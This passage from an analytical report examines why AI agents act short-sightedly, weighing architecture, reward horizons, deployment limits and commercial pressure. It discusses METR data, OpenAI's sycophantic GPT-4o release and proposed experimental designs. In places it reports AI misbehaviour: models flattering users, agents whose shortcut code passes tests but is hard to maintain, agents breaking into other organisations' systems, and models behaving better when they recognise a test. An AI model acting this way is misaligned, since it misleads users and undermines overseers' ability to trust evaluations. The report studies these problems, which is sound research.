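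The researchers also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models to maximise their cash over that period. None of the models they tested finished above the starting balance. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal, which suggests that a lack of long-range foresight can't fully explain the poor results over 500 days. But the starting balance is a demanding standard for 50 days, because a new company may have to spend for weeks before it earns much. The rule-based program's result over the same period would be a better comparison.

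The test most relevant to deployment kept the models the same and changed the scaffold. The main runs used a minimal scaffold that let the model run commands and edit files. The alternatives were the developers' own coding products, Claude Code for Fable 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. In these products, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less cash. Chen and colleagues suspect that the products' instructions, written for software engineering, were responsible, but they couldn't see the full workings of either product. Because cash varied so much between runs of the same set-up, the drop in activity is probably better evidence than the drop in cash.

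Fable 5 ran the company much better in another scaffold, where it made millions, than it did through Claude Code. The weights clearly matter as well, because Grok 4.20 never lasted beyond day 59 in the same scaffold where Fable 5 made millions. A score from a single scaffold therefore can't show how much of a failure is due to the model.

Even the minimal scaffold limited what the model could carry from one week to the next. At the start of every simulated week, it erased the model's history, leaving only the standing instructions and a memory file that the model could edit. The researchers did this because two existing open-source scaffolds had not managed context reliably enough over 500 days. A full run therefore erased the history about 70 times. If a model funded a research project in week 10 but did not record why, the project would appear in week 11 as a cost with no obvious purpose,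 and the model might sensibly cancel it.

### What long tasks show about capacity

A deployment limit can only restrict foresight that the model already has, so it helps to know what length of task models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by the time a human expert needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, then finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

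By this measure, capacity has grown at least 240-fold since GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and had a horizon of about four minutes. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because of the tasks it used.

Other figures in the series are also uncertain. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) calculated that errors in the human times might have inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this could lower them by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

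A tenfold increase in the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rise since GPT-4 was within this easier range of 2 to 30 minutes.

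In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The article notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, such as when choosing a research direction. This would leave models weakest on the work whose value takes longest to appear.

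Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on internal research tasks, which he says are far messier and show much shorter horizons. Even so, the measured gains strongly suggest that current models can sustain at least some tasks for longer than a few minutes.

Completing a long task doesn't show that a model prefers long-term outcomes, because even a long coding task ends when the tests pass, whatever happens to the program next year. An agent may not need much foresight during the task, either. If every small error produces a message identifying what to fix, fixing one error at a time can be enough to finish a job that would take a person two days. METR's tests also don't offer a choice between a smaller success now and a larger one later, so they can't show which a model would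 choose.

Failing a long task is equally poor evidence of impatience, since ordinary errors become more likely as the number of steps grows.

### Could training have taught the sensitivity?

A critic could reply that a countdown has no effect unless the model has learned to react to it, and that training may have taught it to hurry. Suppose training stops every attempt at 200,000 tokens and gives no reward for unfinished work. A policy that tracks its remaining tokens and wraps up in time will get more reward than one that doesn't. If a company later runs the model in a scaffold that could continue the job in a fresh session, the model may still wrap up even though it no longer needs to.

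A penalty for length could have a similar effect. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and another 10,000 tokens of checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 84% but incurs a penalty of 0.1 points. The expected gain is only 0.04 points, so training would favour stopping, even if the user would happily pay for the extra check. COLLABLLM, for example, uses a penalty for long conversations.

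The evidence that training caused Sonnet 4.5's hurry is only circumstantial, and it comes from people outside Anthropic. Cognition noticed that the model ran more commands in parallel early in its context and became more cautious near the context limit, and guessed that it had been trained to anticipate how many tokens its commands would produce. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Kellogg (2025) suspected that Anthropic had trained the model on the habits of Claude Code, such as communicating through files and summarising near the limit.

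If the guesses are right, training and deployment together produced the hurry. Cognition stopped it without changing the weights, by making the window look larger, which suggests that the model had learned to respond to the remaining space rather than to stop after a certain amount of work. A habit learned from a length penalty might be harder to remove, because the model could keep giving short answers even when it sees no limit. To find out which kind of habit a model has, researchers would need to train versions with and without the penalty or cap, then test each version with and without a limit.

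## Do funding and competition make the models themselves short-sighted?

Someone at the company decides whether training stops every attempt at 200,000 tokens or penalises long answers. Critics of the industry suspect that money explains many of these choices. Investors want growth, rivals keep releasing new models, and companies settle for whatever works soonest.

AI companies may act for the short term without making their models do so. If a company rushes an agent to market three months early, the agent may still plan well. Conversely, a patient charity might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings because it can't afford to follow users for a year, and end up with a chatbot that flatters them.

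Commercial pressure can change how a model behaves only by changing the training data, the reward, which trained version the company releases, or the settings of the finished product.

### How investors can make a patient manager cut corners

Economists have long argued about corporate short-termism, and many have dismissed the worry. They argued that if a manager sacrifices good investments to raise this quarter's earnings, sensible investors will mark the shares down, so a manager who cares about the share price will invest properly. Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that this argument can fail even if managers never fool investors.

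In Stein's economic model, part of a firm's earnings will last and part is temporary. Investors see only the total, so they take high earnings today as a partial sign of high earnings later. A manager can raise today's earnings by taking them from the next period, for instance by cutting customer service, and the cost rises with the amount taken. Investors can't see this, but they know managers are tempted to do it, so they mark down every firm's reported earnings by the amount they expect managers to have added. A manager who added nothing would get the same markdown and look worse than the rest. So every manager shifts earnings forward, investors aren't deceived, and every firm is worth less than it could be. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

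The manager keeps cutting until one more dollar today costs the firm this much in the next period:

c′ = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the discount rate on the firm's shares, π is the fraction of managers' own shares that they will sell at today's price, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how strongly current earnings affect investors' forecasts. With r at 10%, the formula gives these results.

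| Fraction of shares sold now (π) | Weight on current earnings (α) | Next period's cost of the last dollar gained today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | $1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $1.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $1.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | $2.75 |

In the third row, managers plan to hold 90% of their shares indefinitely, yet they turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 83%.

Stein notes that π can also stand for the chance of a takeover or the firm's need to sell new shares to raise money. AI companies raise a lot of money, so their π may be high. But current earnings reveal little about a start-up whose main product doesn't exist yet, so its α is low and it should feel little pressure to inflate its earnings. Stein therefore cautions against judging mature firms by the experience of start-ups.

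Investors might instead judge an AI company by its growth. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied firms that can pursue either growth or profit margins, and how that choice interacts with what the stock market emphasises. If investors infer an AI company's value from its number of users, the company has a reason to inflate that number in ways that do harm later. This extension to AI is an inference, but it fits fast-growing companies that still need outside money better than an explanation based on quarterly profit does.

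### How much companies give up

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 firms for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, and 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. In an earlier draft, Graham and colleagues also reported that most would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the quarter. Many thought this was the lesser evil, because even a small miss can make the share price fall sharply. This is close to the trap Stein described. However, only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and their answers may differ from what they do.

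Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the problem is overblown. In Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?*, he points out that most executives in the survey would make only a small sacrifice and 2% would make a large one. He adds that many studies of listed companies find no short-termism, and most of the others find only a little. American companies' spending on research and development has also been growing faster than the economy.

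The research figures are weak evidence against Stein's version of the argument. Company accounts list research spending separately, so investors can see it and managers gain less by cutting it. Under Stein's argument, the cuts should come in spending that accounts don't show separately. Share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investment, but Stein's model predicts this too, because a project that clears an 83% hurdle is very good news.

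Investors can easily see an AI company's data centre, but not an extra month of testing or a training reward that accounts for what happened to users a year later. A company could therefore spend enormous sums on computing that will take years to pay off and still neglect that kind of testing and training.

Roe also distinguishes between when a company pays and who pays. A factory that dumps waste into a river may never pay for the damage. If it doesn't, patient shareholders would have no more reason to stop the dumping than impatient ones.

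Some complaints about chatbots involve harm that doesn't affect the company. Suppose a chatbot encourages someone to send a message that ends a friendship, and that person keeps subscribing for ten years. The company loses nothing, however far ahead it plans. Longer-term investors would help only if the harm eventually hurt the company through cancelled subscriptions, lawsuits or a bad reputation.

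### Races and overconfidence

Competition can push companies to cut precautions even when they give the future full weight. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

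Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the runner-up gains by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, and the leader can't be more careful than that without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the rivals mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

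These teams don't discount the future at all, so a company's recklessness is poor evidence that the company cares only about the short term. The safety level is also unrelated to whether the winning AI flatters people or patches code badly. The race would explain short-sighted AI models only if training a far-sighted one took extra time, as precautions do.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds some causes. A race for market share can unbalance research spending, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Companies may also lack the money to pay for a catastrophe, which limits what they stand to lose, much as bankruptcy limited the player's losses in the coin game. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects markets to discipline companies more for product faults than for accidents that harm outsiders. If he is right,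 competition should correct some short-sighted behaviour, because a coding agent that leaves a mess mostly hurts its buyer. But the buyer still has to notice the mess and connect it with the agent.

The strongest version of the institutional view treats all of these pressures as one process. People prefer quick results, quarterly reports and elections build that preference into institutions, and the institutions then use AI to pursue short-term aims even faster. On this view, companies can't be expected to hold back, because any company that slows down will lose to competitors that don't.

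Some evidence supports the part of the claim about companies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This clause links competition to safety rules, but it has no bearing on how far ahead a model looks. The broader claim is also hard to reconcile with two things researchers in the same society have built, a chess network that learned to look ahead and a training method, COLLABLLM, that scores a reply partly by how the conversation continues.

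Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and worked at Google until 2023, made a narrower claim to Fortune. In Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, he says that short-term profits drive research for the companies' owners, while researchers pursue problems they are curious about. His opinion is informed, but it concerns people's motives, and he offers no evidence about how models behave. His remark about researchers also weakens the market explanation, since curious people would presumably choose problems with quick, clear results at a university too.

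### From usage targets to training

The best evidence of a link between commercial pressure and a model's behaviour concerns OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some staff objected because success had until then meant impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

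This measure played a part in the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on users. People preferred one version's answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released that version despite some testers' doubts.

This is a documented case of a usage measure influencing which version of a model people received. OpenAI's selection resembles the outer loops in which researchers copied the most successful agents, although OpenAI chose from only a handful of versions. The reporting doesn't establish that a rival forced the choice, and a company with no competitors might also pick the version its users liked best.

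After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to its March version, which was one of the last couple of updates Altman had called sycophantic. The March version was better than earlier ones at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Its choice of version had more to do with capability than with keeping people in conversation.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 gave users less validation and did more to challenge delusional thinking, and some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever before. He linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Platformer, Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650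 million in October, while use of ChatGPT had levelled off.

In December, Altman declared a "code red". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that he wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks while staff improved ChatGPT. His memo asked for "better use of user signals", a source of training data that includes users' one-click ratings. Training on these signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had also raised the number of daily users, an increase that one person who had worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

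Online notes on the article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quote further details. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on the method, even though some staff had warned that using it too much could make the model unsafe.

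This is about as direct a link as outsiders are likely to get. A rival gained users, OpenAI set a usage goal, and within weeks its chief executive asked for more use of a particular kind of feedback. But the reporting doesn't show how the memo changed the reward in later training runs, or whether it made the resulting models more short-sighted. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the method's worst effects.

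Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default from May 2026, asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice. This is a small piece of evidence the other way, because a company trying to prolong every conversation would probably have kept those questions. But shorter, tidier answers might also bring people back the next day, so the change is consistent with a daily-user target too.

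In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It said it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. The 5% target two months later doesn't contradict this, since a more useful product should gain users. But counting return visits can't separate people the chatbot helped from people who have come to depend on it, like the person who chatted every night without sleeping any better.

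The statement is about what the company tracks, which may differ from what training rewards. There is good evidence that OpenAI trained on ratings and on choices between answers. There is also evidence that it used return visits to choose between finished versions, but we can only guess whether it has ever used them directly as a reward.

### Release deadlines and testing

Competition can also shorten the time between training a model and releasing it. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and attributes the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to a question about the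 cuts by pointing to the updated Preparedness Framework, according to the newsletter Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

Skipping a test doesn't change a model's weights and can only let through a fault that the test would have found. Much of the testing in these reports concerned dangers such as help with biological weapons, so any link between skipped tests and short-sighted behaviour is an inference.

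This explanation is plausible for harms that build up slowly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because people who were already struggling may have used it more. But the study could not have been done in a week. If a company tests two chatbots for five days, and one of them makes people lonelier over several months, the test will probably miss the difference.

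Fast releases don't have to produce worse models, either. During the code red, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said at a Fortune conference that the company wanted to improve its models faster (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month. Platformer reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, one version matched or beat human professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on work tasks from 44 occupations. Models score well on that test by producing substantial pieces of work, which a model that always took shortcuts would presumably do badly.

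### When customers pay for longer work

Some customers need models that aren't short-sighted. A company paying for an agent to do a day's programming has no use for one that stops after ten minutes. If such customers bring in enough revenue, competition should push AI companies to train models on longer tasks.

AI companies can make money from coding and other business uses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained customers in these areas. OpenAI had also missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) puts Anthropic's reported annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by August 2026, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. By then, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become one of the leading tools for developers.

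A company competing for both chatbot users and programmers may have to prioritize one over the other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the code red delayed OpenAI's work on advertising and autonomous agents. But OpenAI did not neglect coding for long. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Business Today (2026) reports that Altman told staff its coding product, Codex, had grown by 50%.

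These figures show that people want agents for long tasks, but not that companies lengthened training episodes in response. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, also grew during some of the industry's fiercest competition. Competition evidently didn't prevent this growth, though it may not have caused it.

The market probably rewards only the results that buyers see before they pay. A firm might try two coding agents for a week on the crontab library from the start of this report. One agent defines the missing name for the whole file, and the other repairs a single function. Both repairs pass the tests, so the firm picks the cheaper agent. Months later, a new feature fails, and a programmer spends an afternoon fixing it without connecting the failure to the agent. Even agents that can work for a whole week could win such a trial and still leave code that is hard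 to maintain.

A firm that recorded which agent wrote each change could notice the pattern and switch suppliers. This would give AI companies a reason to care about maintenance, even if their own investors became no more patient.

### The 2026 pauses

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, which is evidence that competition still leaves companies some choice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Reuters, citing the Wall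 Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

According to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, Altman told TIME in August that safety mattered more than momentum. The pauses give his claim some support, because delays cost money when a rival is ahead. But the companies paused after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Another break-in could bring lawsuits, new laws or a failed share sale within a year, so even a company that planned only a year ahead had good reason to pause.

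Anthropic had changed its policy in the other direction in February. It had once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead.

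The change is good evidence that competition affects what a company will promise, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic had become less patient. A company that cared a great deal about the next fifty years might also refuse to stop alone if it believed less careful rivals would take its place.

We can't infer much about the models' time horizons from the pauses or the weaker pledge. A company that pauses a training run for two weeks and then resumes it with the same data and reward should get much the same policy.

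## What evidence could separate the explanations?

The crontab patch could have come from a network that can't look ahead, a reward that covered only one task, a tight limit at deployment or a company in a hurry.

Seeing the agent take the same kind of shortcut again doesn't help distinguish these explanations. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If both predict the shortcut in 60% of jobs, that ratio is 1, so even a thousand shortcuts wouldn't change the odds.

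Suppose someone loosens the token limit. The training explanation predicts shortcuts in 58% of jobs, and the token-limit explanation predicts them in 20%. If the agent takes the shortcut in six of ten jobs, the odds in favour of the training explanation over the token-limit explanation rise by a factor of about 45.

The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts will happen to the shortcut rate when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

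| What changes | If architecture is the cause | If the reward horizon is the cause | If deployment limits are the cause | If company pressure is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network design better at looking ahead | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| A longer reward horizon | Little change | Falls | Little change | Falls if pressure had shortened the rewards |
| Looser limits on the same weights | Little change | Little change | Falls | Falls if pressure had tightened the limits |
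| Less pressure, and the company may change its training and settings | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Less pressure, with the same training, model version and settings | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The reward column covers the case where designers chose short rewards for technical reasons, such as noise, so easing the pressure on the company makes no difference. The last row shows no decreases because the pressure has no remaining way to have an effect.

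If a longer reward horizon doesn't make the system more far-sighted, the network may still be capable of a far-sighted policy that training failed to find. A team could check by first training the network to imitate far-sighted behaviour and then continuing training with long-horizon rewards. If the behaviour survives, the network can represent it and the rewards support it, so the earlier training had failed to find it.

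### Changing two things at once

A team can compare two causes, such as training rewards and token limits in deployment, by varying both. For example, it could train several models on short rewards, which cover the tests for one task, and several on long rewards, which also cover later tasks on the same code. It could then run every model under tight and loose token limits and count the shortcuts.

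| | Tight limits | Loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on short rewards | 60% | 58% |
| Trained on long rewards | 22% | 20% |

Longer rewards lower the rate by 38 points under either limit (60 − 22 and 58 − 20). Looser limits lower it by 2 points after either kind of training. The 20% that remains after both changes might come from the architecture or from ordinary mistakes.

By the usual statistical standards, the team would need about 25 jobs in each cell to detect the 38-point effect and about 9,500 to detect the 2-point one. It would also need several training runs of each kind, because the same recipe with a different random start might produce a model that behaves differently, and testing one model on more jobs wouldn't reveal that.

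The two causes may also depend on each other, as in this second set of invented numbers.

| | Tight limits | Loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on short rewards | 60% | 55% |
| Trained on long rewards | 50% | 15% |

Here longer rewards lower the rate by 10 points under tight limits and 40 under loose ones. Loosening the limits alone would lower it by 5 points, and changing both would lower it by 45. This could happen because a model that has learned to plan for later tasks may still lack the tokens to do so under tight limits. How much of the problem is due to training therefore depends on the limits, and reporting only the average effect of 25 points would hide this.

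### Experiments that vary the reward horizon

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) reports the published experiment that comes closest to a clean test of the horizon. An agent has to identify a hidden target, and it can answer at once or first call tools, which give imperfect clues and carry a penalty for use. Two clues might identify the target only in combination, for example, so an agent that valued each call by its immediate gain would make neither call.

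The researchers changed only the discount factor γ, keeping the network and the reward for each step the same. The best policy looks one step ahead at γ = 0 and plans for the final result at γ = 1. Before examining the trained models, the researchers picked out situations where these two policies choose differently.

Between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the models' choices switched from mostly matching the one-step policy to mostly matching the planner. Raising γ above about 0.95 made little difference. Models trained on different rewards had similarly accurate internal estimates of what the target was likely to be, so poorer understanding of the clues doesn't explain the one-step choices.

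Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the same problem written in words. Rewarding each step separately again produced one-step choices, and rewarding the final result produced planning, even when the researchers reworded the task. This is good evidence that the reward horizon can cause short-sighted choices in a language model. But the task was small, and the prompt included each tool's reliability, which an agent repairing a real program would have to find out.

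The discount factor γ is unlikely to explain short-sightedness in ordinary language-model training, because nearly all training frameworks set it to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Differences between published models are more likely to come from where the episode ends and what the reward covers. When the only reward comes at the end, a γ below 1 mostly acts as a penalty for length.

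That penalty can remove useful work or wasted effort. In *ProCredit* (2026), agents trained with discounting took fewer turns and lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces the discounted value of the remaining reward by 5%, even if the turn was a sensible check. In *GEM* (2025), discounting helped in a game where a model guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns whether the answer is higher or lower. A smaller γ pushed the model towards halving the range each time, which is the best strategy. Both sets of agents would have looked impatient if judged only by how many turns they took.

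The choice of which runs to report can also affect the result. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats each training run three times and tests each model with ten random seeds on its two main test sets. It uses the same test seeds for discounted and undiscounted models, which makes the comparison fairer. Among the discounted settings that did at least as well in training as the undiscounted run, it selects the one with the shortest answers. This is a sensible way to find a useful setting, but it leaves out settings where discounting did harm.

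### When longer training brings other changes

Longer-horizon training usually also involves more data, more computation and harder tasks. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger agent working at a computer terminal. They cut off the stronger agent's examples after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, depending on the version, and gave each version eight attempts at every test task.

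| Cut-off (tokens) | Training time (hours) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 22 | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35 | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 51 | 110 | 26 |

Models trained with the shortest cut-off tended to stop too early, while those with the longest tended to carry on for too long. The cut-off may not be the only cause, because the model with the longest cut-off also trained for five times as long, and only the longer examples showed how to recover from late mistakes. The choice of examples also mattered. Training first on short openings and then on a selected half of the long continuations raised successes from 110 to 122 and took 23% less time than training on everything. None of these models learned from a reward, so the study can't show what a longer reward horizon would do.

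A team can't hold everything constant when it lengthens an episode. If episodes grow from one step to ten, the same number of steps covers a tenth as many tasks, and the same number of tasks requires ten times as many steps. The neatest solution is to keep the episode length fixed and change only how far back rewards are credited, as MONA did. Dubey and colleagues plan another useful control, starting every comparison from an identical copy of the simulated economy with the same shocks. In the shopping experiment with hindsight, by contrast, the later judge also knew more about the product, so timing wasn't the only difference.

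In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), Shen, Bai and colleagues trained web-browsing agents with different step limits, then tested them all with a limit of 30. The agent trained with a limit of five often stopped early anyway. Most of the tasks take around six steps, so its training would have cut off many attempts before they could earn any reward. These results come close to filling one column of the crossed table, and testing the same agents under a tight limit would fill the other.

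Deployment mattered in the same setting. When an agent built on an ordinary Gemma 3 model declared a task finished, Shen and colleagues had the software prompt it to check again. This raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28% without further training. Too many prompts confused the agent and sometimes led it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Comparing a model before and after each stage

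Comparing saved copies of a model from different points in training can show when a behaviour appears. Several teams have done this to study sycophancy, which is related to short-sightedness but not the same.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, in which a model learns to imitate example answers), after training on preferences between answers, and in their final form. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score after SFT was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

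*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger increase in OLMo 3 7B, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model dropped it 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after preference training. In a similar test by Yang and colleagues, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

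The tests differed in their questions and in how the user objected. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) points to a further problem with any rate of switching to the user's suggestion. A model switches only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose a suggestion pushes two models equally, by 3 units. A model whose original answer led by 2 units switches, while one whose answer led by 4 doesn't. A training stage that makes a model more certain can therefore lower the rate without making the model less open to influence.

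Yao and colleagues measured two behaviours separately in 13 saved models and found that they had different origins. Models straight from pretraining already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. But they mostly kept their answer when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Dropping the answer in that situation became common only after later training.

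A shortcut rate has the same weakness. If a training stage makes the proper repair easier for a model, the model may take fewer shortcuts without giving later tasks any more weight. Researchers could first check that each saved model can carry out the repair when told to, then vary how much the repair would help later and find the point at which each model changes its choice.

Comparing training stages shows when a behaviour changed but doesn't isolate the cause, since the data and the objective usually change together. Blank and colleagues went further by retraining. In one part of OLMo's preference data, a large model had written the preferred answers and a much smaller one had written the rejected answers. A model trained on these pairs gave way 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

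No user rated those pairs, and the wider preference data contained no clear example of an assistant abandoning a correct answer. The large model was more sycophantic than the small one, and training passed on the difference. A rise in flattery after preference training is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that short-term human approval caused it. The experiments that varied the timing of the judge's feedback are better evidence.

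Averages can also hide which parts of a behavior a model inherited from earlier training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 saved copies from 30 lines of open models. In most lines, some tendency to give way to pressure existed before post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. But which questions a released model gave way on depended much more on its own later training. For Tülu 3 8B, they first predicted this pattern from the model's answers without pressure. Adding results from its preference-stage copy removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from another model trained from the same base by a different route removed only 19%.

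### Telling impatience from other faults

A weak model can look impatient because it fails at anything long. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned short workflows perfectly, but this didn't ensure success on longer ones. A model of the same size trained on the longest workflows completed 17 of 20, so size alone didn't prevent success on long workflows. In the longest condition, a model with 27 billion parameters was trained on 64 examples per update and the smaller models on eight, so any advantage the larger model had might have come from the extra examples.

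Tests with explicit deadlines can help separate weakness from impatience. Suppose a model can choose $100 in a month or $300 in a year, and is told in one version of the question that the money must arrive within six months and in another that it must arrive within two years. A patient model that understands the question will take the $100 under the shorter deadline and the $300 under the longer one. An impatient model will take the $100 both times. If swapping the order of the options changes the choice, as it did for the small model tested by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the result is evidence of weakness and reveals little about patience.

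A high score over a long period doesn't show that a system is far-sighted either. The agents in *When Greedy Wins* kept their advantage in games six times as long as their training games, but their choices remained short-sighted. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which useful exploration was rare.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. If training on long rewards makes models better at spotting tests, the crossed design will overestimate the effect of those rewards. A partial check is to put the same choice in an obvious exam and in the middle of an ordinary job, then compare how often models take the shortcut. If long-reward models do much better only in the exam, their apparent foresight may be a response to being tested. A small gap between the two settings would be reassuring, though the models might have recognised both as tests.

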